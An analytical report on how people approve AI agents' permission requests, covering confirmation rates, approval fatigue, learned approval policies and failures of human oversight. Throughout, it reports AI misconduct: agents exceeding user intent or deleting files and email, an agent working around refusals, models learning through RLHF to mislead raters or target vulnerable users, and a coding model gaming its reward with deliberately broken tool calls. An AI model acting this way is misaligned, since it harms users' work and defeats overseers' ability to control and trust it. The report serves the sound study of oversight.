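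An agent's confirmation rate is also weak evidence that it will stay within its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking or attempting actions nobody had requested, though it rarely did so. Yet the two models had almost the same confirmation rate during computer use. OpenAI had also stopped using extra cautious prompts to prevent GPT-5.6 from overwriting users' work, and instead trained the model to avoid this. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting in 83 per cent of tests, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-5.5.

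Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, seems to ask more. OpenAI tells developers that Astra is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and that it may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. OpenAI also tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The two changes may be related, but OpenAI's figures don't establish that asking caused the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

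### What the confirmation rates leave out

An agent that asked before every action would have a recall of 100 per cent, so a developer also needs to measure how often the agent asks unnecessarily. Suppose 10 of every 100 actions need confirmation, and an agent asks about all 10 and about 18 of the other 90. Its recall is perfect, but nearly two thirds of its questions are unnecessary. OpenAI tests for unnecessary confirmations separately, and its main confirmation scores don't include the results.

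The rates also don't measure how users respond to the question. In the Operator card, OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90 per cent. If Operator asked before 92 per cent of risky actions, users would have to catch about 98 per cent of the mistakes they were asked about to achieve that reduction. With the 13.6 per cent catch rate from Anthropic's coding study, the reduction would be about 12.5 per cent. This shows how much the benefit depends on attentive users, though it isn't an estimate of Operator's real performance, because the products and tasks were different.

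None of this work tests RLHF on access-control decisions. He and colleagues used a written reward, Pugnana and colleagues used labelled cases, and OpenAI's example datasets and written policies could produce high confirmation rates without anyone comparing runs. The nearest result is ChatGPT agent's 100 per cent confirmation rate for editing permissions, such as those on a document in cloud storage. It suggests that training can make a model stop reliably before an action it recognises as a change of access.

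An agent with that habit would probably have asked before attaching the administrator role in the billing incident, but perhaps also before attaching the correct one. A more useful test would be to give the agent the same task with a suitable role in some runs and an excessive one in others, then count how often it asked in each. If it asked equally often in both, it would have learned to recognise role changes but not excessive access.

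## Approving without reviewing

Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97 per cent, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be right, but careful review could produce the same rate.

An approval rate gives only an upper limit on how many harmful requests approvers stop. People who refuse 3 requests in 100 stop at most 3 harmful ones. If 10 per cent of requests were harmful, they could be catching at most 30 per cent of those, but if 1 per cent were harmful, they could be catching anywhere from none to all of them.

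The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is just as hard to interpret. Standing rules remove requests that the user would have approved anyway, so the approval rate should fall as more people write such rules. It may have risen because the agent's requests became safer or because people became less selective. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

### One dangerous command per session

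Better evidence comes from the study Anthropic published in August 2026, the source of the 13.6 per cent catch rate used in earlier calculations. A research vendor hired the 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The vendor planted the dangerous command partway through a session by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic also had its automatic reviewer judge the same commands.

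The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

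The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, about 5 per cent. The same features seem to have made these commands hard for both the reviewer and people to catch. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of all prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but after 50 prompts the testers were treating dangerous commands almost the same as any others.

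The result calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result a week before making that product the default. Its post includes none of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they suited the model. The post also gives no false-block rate for either side of the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

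Some testers may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, since none of their own projects were at stake. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which is enough to estimate the average to within about two percentage points, counting only sampling error. But the fall from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group, or whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

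Even so, the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily. If people working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59 per cent. Willison, who wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about other attacks, accepts that constant requests to click "OK" won't produce safe behaviour. He also notes that the automatic reviewer missed 11 per cent.

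The result describes typical reviewers rather than careful ones. Anthropic acknowledged in its March post that someone who carefully checks every action by hand would arguably be worse off letting its model do the checking.

People do better when reviewing is all they have to do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt caught 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45 per cent), although the violations were often subtle. They had no coding to do, and half the requests they judged were unsafe. Anthropic's testers met one unsafe request in a whole session of ordinary work, which is much closer to how people use an agent.

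### Switching the prompts off

Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets it run some shell commands without asking for approval. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter, such as Python, to run any code. An agent that may run any Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere without asking. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, or only of those who have written a rule, in which case about a quarter of all active users have a broad rule.

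A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. These two choices are very different. It is sensible to stop prompts for a harmless command that runs the project's tests. Skipping all prompts can also be reasonable if the agent is working on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it.

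Some people grant permanent permission just to dismiss the prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before its user study, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" for this reason. Only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a saved rule is poor evidence that the user wanted one.

Approving an agent's actions without reviewing them can lead to destroyed, corrupted or leaked files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that caused such harm or could have. Most come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its labels.

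Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. Automatic approval played a part in about three quarters of these (the 80 mentioned earlier), which meant that nobody was reviewing individual actions. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information for a sound decision. Six reports involved both problems. The model's own mistakes were a factor in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software in 218.

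These counts don't measure how often careless approval causes harm. People write a public report when an agent deletes their work, but seldom when a confirmation prompt prevents the deletion. Also, 83 of the reports describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

According to one report, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its deletion protection so that it could clear up duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

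### What practitioners say they check

Most people who use agents at work have a sense of which requests deserve attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
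|---|---:|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check the file that the request names | 32% |
| Approve by default | 21% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 77% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 64% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |

Respondents mostly weigh sensible factors. Nearly all (98 per cent) are more willing to grant read-only access, and 81 per cent are more willing when the request has clear limits. Two thirds are less willing when the request doesn't fit the task. Sixty-two per cent would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56 per cent would never give it full administrative control of a machine. By these standards, most respondents should have balked at the role in the billing incident, provided they recognised what it was.

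Eighty-two per cent are also more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment, which supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would have been on their own machines.

These answers are still hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. If nearly half of reviewers read requests carefully, and careful readers notice a clearly dangerous command, the catch rate should be close to half. Either people overrate how carefully they read, or careful reading isn't enough, or the testers behaved differently from practitioners at work. The first seems likely to be part of the explanation, because few people like to report that they approve things without looking.

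*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64 per cent often did so for at least one type. They did discriminate by risk. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent, and highest for reaching the internet or connected tools, at 36 per cent.

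Developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote were about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review happens after the code is written, on a fixed text that colleagues can check again. To approve an action, a developer has to predict what a command will do while in the middle of something else.

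Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more careless approval than others for six of the seven types of action. A survey can't show that awareness causes carelessness, and such an effect would be surprising. But the findings give little reason to expect that teaching developers about the risks will fix the problem.

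These are also people's own accounts of their habits. Approving a request without close review is not always a mistake, for example when it is the fortieth request to run the same test.

### Habituation

The most familiar explanation is habituation, in which a person responds less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Habituation in people who review agents is called approval fatigue.

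Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues as evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see them repeatedly. According to the research summarised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people also tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, and how well a browser warning works depends strongly on its design. An AI agent's permission prompt usually looks much the same whether the command lists a folder's contents or deletes the folder.

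Fatigue within a session can explain only part of what Anthropic measured. Testers missed about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 after 50 prompts, so fatigue accounts for at most about 12 of those 95 misses. Habituation in the wider sense could account for more. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving prompts from years of clicking through dialogs, and a break every half hour wouldn't remove it.

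The earlier illustration of fatigue assumed a reviewer who caught everything at first and whose catch rate then fell by 5 per cent of its current value with each request. The testers' catch rate started far lower and fell more slowly, by about 2.4 per cent per prompt if "early" means the first prompt and "late" means the fiftieth.

### Prompts that people cannot judge

Reading a prompt helps only if the prompt contains the information that matters. In one of the file reports, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for both words. It also included an option never to be asked again about that kind of edit. A programmer could, with some effort, work out what the script did. Some shorter prompts are no clearer. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving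 it authorises whatever code the script contains.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products whose prompts show even less. They ask only whether to allow an action, without any context, so the user has to guess. The paper also finds that products tend to put their best explanations in the wrong place. Many show a preview of the changes before an agent edits a file, but most show just the command before an agent runs one.

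Phone users had the same difficulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people paid attention to Android's install-time permission screens or understood them. Not paying attention and not understanding are hard to separate in practice, because people who have learned that prompts make no sense to them have little reason to keep reading them.

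In the same paper's experiment, people shown a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. They approved 43 per cent when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and between 24 and 33 per cent when it also included the user's original instructions and the agent's earlier steps. Giving people the information they need to understand a request therefore seems to prevent a good share of the mistakes. But even in the best case, people whose only task was to review requests approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

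### Hurry and trust

Reviewing takes time that people have usually planned to spend on something else. Anthropic estimates that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 15 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 50 minutes. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they wouldn't read anything and would just test the result and ship it.

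Approving a prompt in a hurry is a different problem from habituation, because a person in a hurry may still understand the prompt and be able to notice danger. Time pressure probably varies more from day to day than habituation does, and a deadline can undo the effect of a well-designed prompt.

People also skip the check when they trust an agent, because they expect to find nothing wrong. In the same survey, 57 per cent were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 32 per cent supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. This is often reasonable, because if an agent's last 500 requests were all fine, the next one probably is too.

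Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it. It is dangerous because people go on trusting the system in the rare case where it is wrong. An agent's permission requests invite this bias, since the agent requesting an action is often also the one describing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor a system less closely when they are busy with other tasks. They also cite Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) for the point that people get less practice at catching a system's failures when it fails less often. Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching an agent's errors as the agent improves.

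People can approve an agent's requests without reviewing them even if they don't fully trust it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 per cent of respondents doubted that agents always do what they claim to be doing, but many of them presumably approve the requests anyway.

Attackers can use hostile content to exploit reviewers who approve without looking, because these reviewers will approve an attacker's action as readily as the agent's own.

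### Reviewers who are in no position to refuse

Some people have doubts about a request but approve it anyway, perhaps because they don't know enough to justify a refusal. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to agree. The finding concerns code, but someone who can't tell what a cloud role allows is in a similar position, because the work is waiting and they have no specific objection to raise.

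People asked to confirm an agent's decision may also lack the authority to refuse. A junior employee might hesitate to hold up a task that a manager has ordered, even when the prompt lets them say no. One developer in the survey said that an agent was creating more work than it saved but that "we are very pressured to use it". There is much less evidence about authority than about the other causes, and both surveys concentrate on developers, who typically have more control over their tools than most office workers do.

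In a company access review, the manager who confirms a list of names may not know what each person's access is for. Someone who loses access they need will complain the next morning, but if the manager leaves access that nobody needs, usually nothing happens for years. So even an attentive manager will find it easier to approve the whole list.

A refusal can also seem pointless. One of the interviewed practitioners refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to try a safer method after a refusal, but they have less reason to refuse requests if they can't see what their refusals achieve.

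*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than it is supposed to be under the company's policy. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that contain a material mistake, with the software set to block them before they take effect. This test is essentially Anthropic's experiment, carried out on a company's own staff and its own kinds of decision. It would give the company a catch rate, which it can't get from its approval log or its policy.

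The causes of approving without reviewing need different remedies. Fewer prompts would help reviewers who are tired or short of time, but not those who can't interpret the prompt. A clearer prompt doesn't help a reviewer who trusts the agent too much to read it. Neither change helps someone who sees the problem but doesn't feel entitled to reject the request.

### Watching instead of approving

Someone who stops reading approval prompts may still be supervising the agent in another way. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work Claude does in response to one message), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions behind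 them. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Other evidence suggests that developers do not accept whatever an agent gives them. Of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of almost 18,000 real coding sessions. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back on its work in 45.7 per cent, mostly by correcting it or reporting failures. These users had chosen to publish their logs, and a language model classified their messages, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code puts to them.

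A permission prompt shows a single action, whereas someone watching the agent can see where the work is heading. They can also ignore long stretches of routine and save their attention for when the agent does something strange.

It is unclear how much protection this gives. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same results more sceptically, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Like an approval rate, an interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions went ahead. A rate of nine per cent could be enough for an agent that rarely attempts harmful actions but far too low for one that often does. Part of the increase may also come from turning off the prompts, since users who can no longer stop the agent by refusing a prompt have to interrupt it instead.

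A further doubt is that people seem to watch agents mostly to check whether the work is any good. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 65 per cent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 per cent because it had chosen a poor approach. About half intervened because it had changed more than they asked, which is a form of overreach, but only 34 per cent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

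Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who granted agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. These developers were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, so the researchers found no sign that experienced users were swapping one safeguard for another.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40 per cent of respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring, although 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped them when necessary. Baumann and colleagues found that the longest turns last almost an hour. Few people will follow an agent's output for that long when they gave it the task so they could do something else.

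Even an attentive watcher may be too late. Summer Yue saw that OpenClaw was deleting her email, told it to stop three times, and still had to run to the computer. Attaching an administrator role takes about a second. The user in the billing incident could have noticed the command as it ran, and it would have been worthwhile to remove the role afterwards. If they had missed the command, reading the agent's code at the end of the day might not have revealed the role, because a role granted by a command needn't appear in the code. Finding it would have meant checking a record of the agent's actions, and only 20 per cent of the people Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed said they kept or audited one.

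## When careless approvals become training data

A careless approval lets one action through. It can do further harm if the software treats it as evidence of what the user wants. The feedback loop works like this:

1. A person approves a request without examining it, and the software logs the answer.
2. The software uses the log to predict which actions the person will approve in future.
3. The agent carries out those actions without asking.
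4. The person no longer sees the requests, so the log gains no refusals that could correct the prediction.

The missing refusals make the loop hard to escape. A reviewer who happens to be alert can refuse a bad request only while the agent still asks for confirmation.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a mild version of this loop. If a user always approves web searches, the software can start approving them automatically. High-risk or irreversible actions still need explicit approval. This is reasonable for most web searches but much riskier for actions such as role changes. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

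*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that approval requests blur the line between using a system and overseeing it. When the software learns from a user's answers, that user is also training it, perhaps without realising.

### How Hedwig learns when to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a prototype coding agent that uses a developer's answers to learn when to check in. They first surveyed 21 programmers who use coding agents. The most common worry, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. In a system that learns from approvals, each approved bug also counts as evidence that the agent is doing well.

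Hedwig handles each action as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action, such as editing a file.
2. The software checks the action against hard constraints, which the developer can write in plain language. One example is "never write to files under config/prod/". Learning can't override these, however many similar edits the developer has approved.
3. If no constraint settles the matter, a classifier gives the action a score between 0 and 1. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and how confident the model says it is.
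4. In the published demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently and appears only in a summary at the end of the session. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead with a note for later inspection. Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.
5. The developer's answer updates the classifier, and Hedwig saves the result for future sessions on the same project.

The classifier is an online logistic regression, which means that it adjusts after every decision instead of waiting for a large batch. Each feature *x* has a weight *w*, and *b* is a constant:

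score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

In the standard form of the method, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and each answer changes the weights like this:

new weight = old weight + step size × (answer − score) × feature

Unexpected answers therefore change the weights most. If Hedwig asks about an action that scores 0.15, an approval has a multiplier of 0.85 and a refusal has a multiplier of −0.15. This makes sense if both answers are equally thoughtful, but even a careless approval moves the weights almost six times as far as a considered refusal.

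Hedwig also has a simpler rule. If a developer has approved at least 90 per cent of past requests, it infers that they want fewer check-ins and lets low-risk plans skip the usual approval. Plans that touch security-sensitive files still need approval.

### A test without careless developers

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They simulated two developers, each with a history of 20 decisions. The cautious developer refused all changes to interfaces, data models and configuration, and the permissive one approved 19 of 20 decisions. Hedwig learned from these histories, while Claude Code received the same preferences as written instructions. The researchers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge which operations each developer would have wanted to review.

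| Agent | Simulated developer | Check-ins | Required check-ins made |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Code | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Code, no instructions | None | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None required |
| Claude Code | Permissive | 0 | None required |

Claude Code missed two changes despite explicit instructions to raise them. Hedwig caught both but interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. The comparison leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, and each result comes from a single run. Shukla and colleagues call the test illustrative and have not yet studied real users.

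The test also can't show what careless approvals would do, because the simulated developers' answers always matched their preferences. If the permissive developer's 19 approvals had come from someone approving without checking the requests, Hedwig would have relaxed in the same way.

### What an approval rate hides

A simple calculation illustrates the problem with a 90 per cent threshold. It is not a result about Hedwig. Suppose a share *q* of some class of actions is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *h* of the wrong ones and approve all the others. They then refuse *hq* of all requests, so:

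approval rate = 1 − *hq*

Suppose an agent attaching roles to accounts picks an excessive role half the time. If reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of the bad choices, the rate in Anthropic's coding study, they would refuse about 7 of the 50 bad changes in every 100. The other 43 would enter the log as approvals. The approval rate would be 1 − 0.136 × 0.5 = 93.2 per cent, so this class of decisions would pass the threshold.

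| Catch rate | Largest share of wrong actions that still gives 90% approval |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 13.6% | 74% |
| 10% or less | 100% |

After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught about 5 per cent of wrong actions. At that rate, they would still approve 95 per cent of the actions in a class that was always wrong.

We can estimate only the product *hq* from approvals alone. An approval rate of 93.2 per cent could come from perfect reviewers and an agent that is wrong 6.8 per cent of the time, or from the testers and an agent that is wrong half the time. More approvals would make the estimate more precise but couldn't separate *h* from *q*.

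A learned score has the same weakness. With enough answers about similar actions, an ordinary logistic regression's score approaches the share that reviewers approved. If the software asks only when the score is below 0.20, it will eventually stop asking unless reviewers refuse more than 80 per cent of the requests. Reviewers who catch only 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests would not refuse that many even if every request were dangerous. Hedwig's hard constraints and separate approval of plans could still stop some of these actions.

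Reviewers also refuse harmless requests. If *f* is the false-block rate, the approval rate becomes 1 − *hq* − *f*(1 − *q*), which has three unknowns. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who saw a conventional prompt approved 91.7 per cent of harmless requests. Those who saw the most informative prompt approved 85.8 per cent but caught far more unsafe requests. A 90 per cent rule would therefore keep interrupting the better reviewers even if the agent never made a mistake, and would soon send careless reviewers fewer requests. The volunteers may have been unusually suspicious, since half of the requests they judged were unsafe.

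### Raters who reward what looks right

In RLHF, human judgments train the model, so a rater who approves bad work can teach it to produce more. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, giving people three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, the raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although it was barely more correct. The share of wrong work they approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent and from 47 to 70 per cent in two versions of the reading task, and from 30 to 48 per cent in programming.

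The raters weren't simply being lazy, since they earned more for correct judgments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). During training, Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests, a criterion they chose to imitate the raters' own checks. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote.

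Later work has cast doubt on these results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined the code and found that, in the reading task, the reward model was never given the text the questions were about. The model being trained usually got too short an extract to work out the answer, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing. With full texts, a newer model and other fixes, one version of the task gave the opposite result, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

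The missing text can't be the whole explanation, because the newer model did not learn to game the reward even with the short extracts, although it learned little else. The reanalysis did not repeat the human study or the programming task. It accepts that the general risk exists, and reports that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

The disputed design is still informative about careless approval. A reward model without access to the text is in much the same position as a reviewer who approves "Grant billing access" without checking which role the command attaches. Both can reward an answer only for sounding right, so an agent trained on such approvals could learn to write reassuring descriptions instead of choosing narrower roles.

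An agent trained on its users' feedback might also learn which users approve anything and overreach only with them, which average figures would barely show. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found a similar pattern in models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Nobody appears to have tested this with permission prompts.

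Feedback can also teach an agent to ask for the wrong reasons. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses, sometimes releasing a new version within five hours. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Earlier, the model had learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples. In both cases, the model exploited a gap in the feedback, and an approval log has a similar gap wherever the agent has stopped asking.

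### Estimating the catch rate

The most direct remedy is to measure *h* with harmless test requests whose correct answers are known. Dividing the refusal rate by *h* then estimates *q*. In the role example, a refusal rate of 6.8 per cent and a catch rate of 13.6 per cent would mean that half of the actions were wrong.

Anthropic made this measurement in its coding study, but doesn't report using the result to correct what a system learns from approvals. Other versions of the measurement are proposals. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses observing, for a set period, whether the people who oversee high-risk AI systems detect errors and intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers' training include cases known to be wrong.

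Test requests work better for groups than for individuals. If one developer refuses 3 of 20 test requests, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 36 per cent. If they refuse 6.8 per cent of real requests, the share of wrong actions could then be from 19 to 100 per cent. More tests would narrow the range but would also add to the prompts that tire people out. The tests must also resemble the agent's real mistakes. Obviously dangerous commands are easier to notice than a slightly excessive role, so testing with them would overstate how well reviewers catch such mistakes and make the agent seem more reliable than it is.

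### Weighting approvals and refusals

Software could also give more weight to an approval when the reviewer shows signs of real review, such as opening the details of a command, because that approval is stronger evidence that a role is not excessive. An approval lowers the probability that a role is excessive from 50 to only 46 per cent if the reviewer has the testers' catch rate, but to zero if the reviewer catches everything.

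Hedwig records how carefully developers review changes and counts "deliberate approvals" separately in its reports. Shukla and colleagues have not tested whether those approvals are more often correct. Time alone is a poor measure of care, since a slow answer may only mean that the reviewer was doing something else. Wen's raters spent longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. This would give stronger evidence of review, but it is too much work for every prompt.

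Refusals usually deserve more weight than approvals. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt in the workflow experiment refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests and 8.3 per cent of harmless ones. They were about 5.4 times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a harmless one, but only about 1.7 times as likely to approve a harmless request as an unsafe one. One refusal is therefore stronger evidence that a kind of action is unsafe than three approvals are that it is safe.

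Hedwig already stores developers' corrections and adds relevant ones to the model's later prompts. But a refusal can be ambiguous. A user who rejects the administrator role may want a narrower one, or may not want the agent to change roles at all. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

### Learning from what happens afterwards

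Later reversals can reveal approvals that the user came to regret. Cursor has applied this idea to code by tracking whether its agent's edits stay in the project. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a comparison involving real users, Cursor's training increased this measure by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a related method for RLHF that uses simulated hindsight to inform the feedback.

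Reversals are less useful as training data for access decisions, because an excessive role rarely causes a problem that anyone notices. If the software counts every role that nobody has revoked as a success, it repeats the mistake of counting every approval as a success.

An audit avoids this by checking the outcome directly. In the role example, someone could pick ten past grants at random and compare each role with the original request. If half of all grants were excessive, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about one in a thousand. The audit doesn't depend on how attentive the original reviewers were, and it can include actions the agent took without asking. Rarer mistakes require larger samples. If 5 per cent of grants are wrong, a sample of about 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

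Anthropic tried a form of outcome audit by having a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model graded the harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the sample included only flagged sessions. A random sample that included silent approvals would be more useful for correcting a learned policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly proposes auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

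### Letting permissions expire

Permissions that expire can limit how long a mistaken inference lasts. Permanent approvals "silently widen the trusted surface", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Some products, such as Claude Cowork, start each new session without the old permissions. Hedwig lets a developer withdraw trust in one area, such as interface changes, without erasing everything else it has learned, but the developer still has to notice that something is wrong.

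Shukla and colleagues suggest a version of Hedwig's 90 per cent rule that gives recent decisions extra weight, to keep up with changing preferences, but they haven't built it. It could make the problem worse when a reviewer is getting tired, because the most recent approvals would also be the least careful.

Expiry has a similar limit if renewal depends on another prompt. With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent at each renewal, an excessive permission would have a 56 per cent chance of surviving four renewals. It is safer to let a permission lapse unless someone asks for it again and explains why they need it. Permissions that nobody uses would then disappear without a review.

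## Asking less often and making each request count

Developers can improve human review by sending people fewer requests or by making each request harder to approve without reading it. Sending fewer requests has limited benefit, because the testers in Anthropic's coding study missed most dangerous commands even before they had time to tire. A larger improvement would require deciding dangerous requests without the reviewer or changing how the reviewer reads them.

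*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit where the agent can work, 15 asked for approval during the task, and 14 let users write rules. The paper concludes that no existing approach combines strong security with little effort from the user.

### Standing rules
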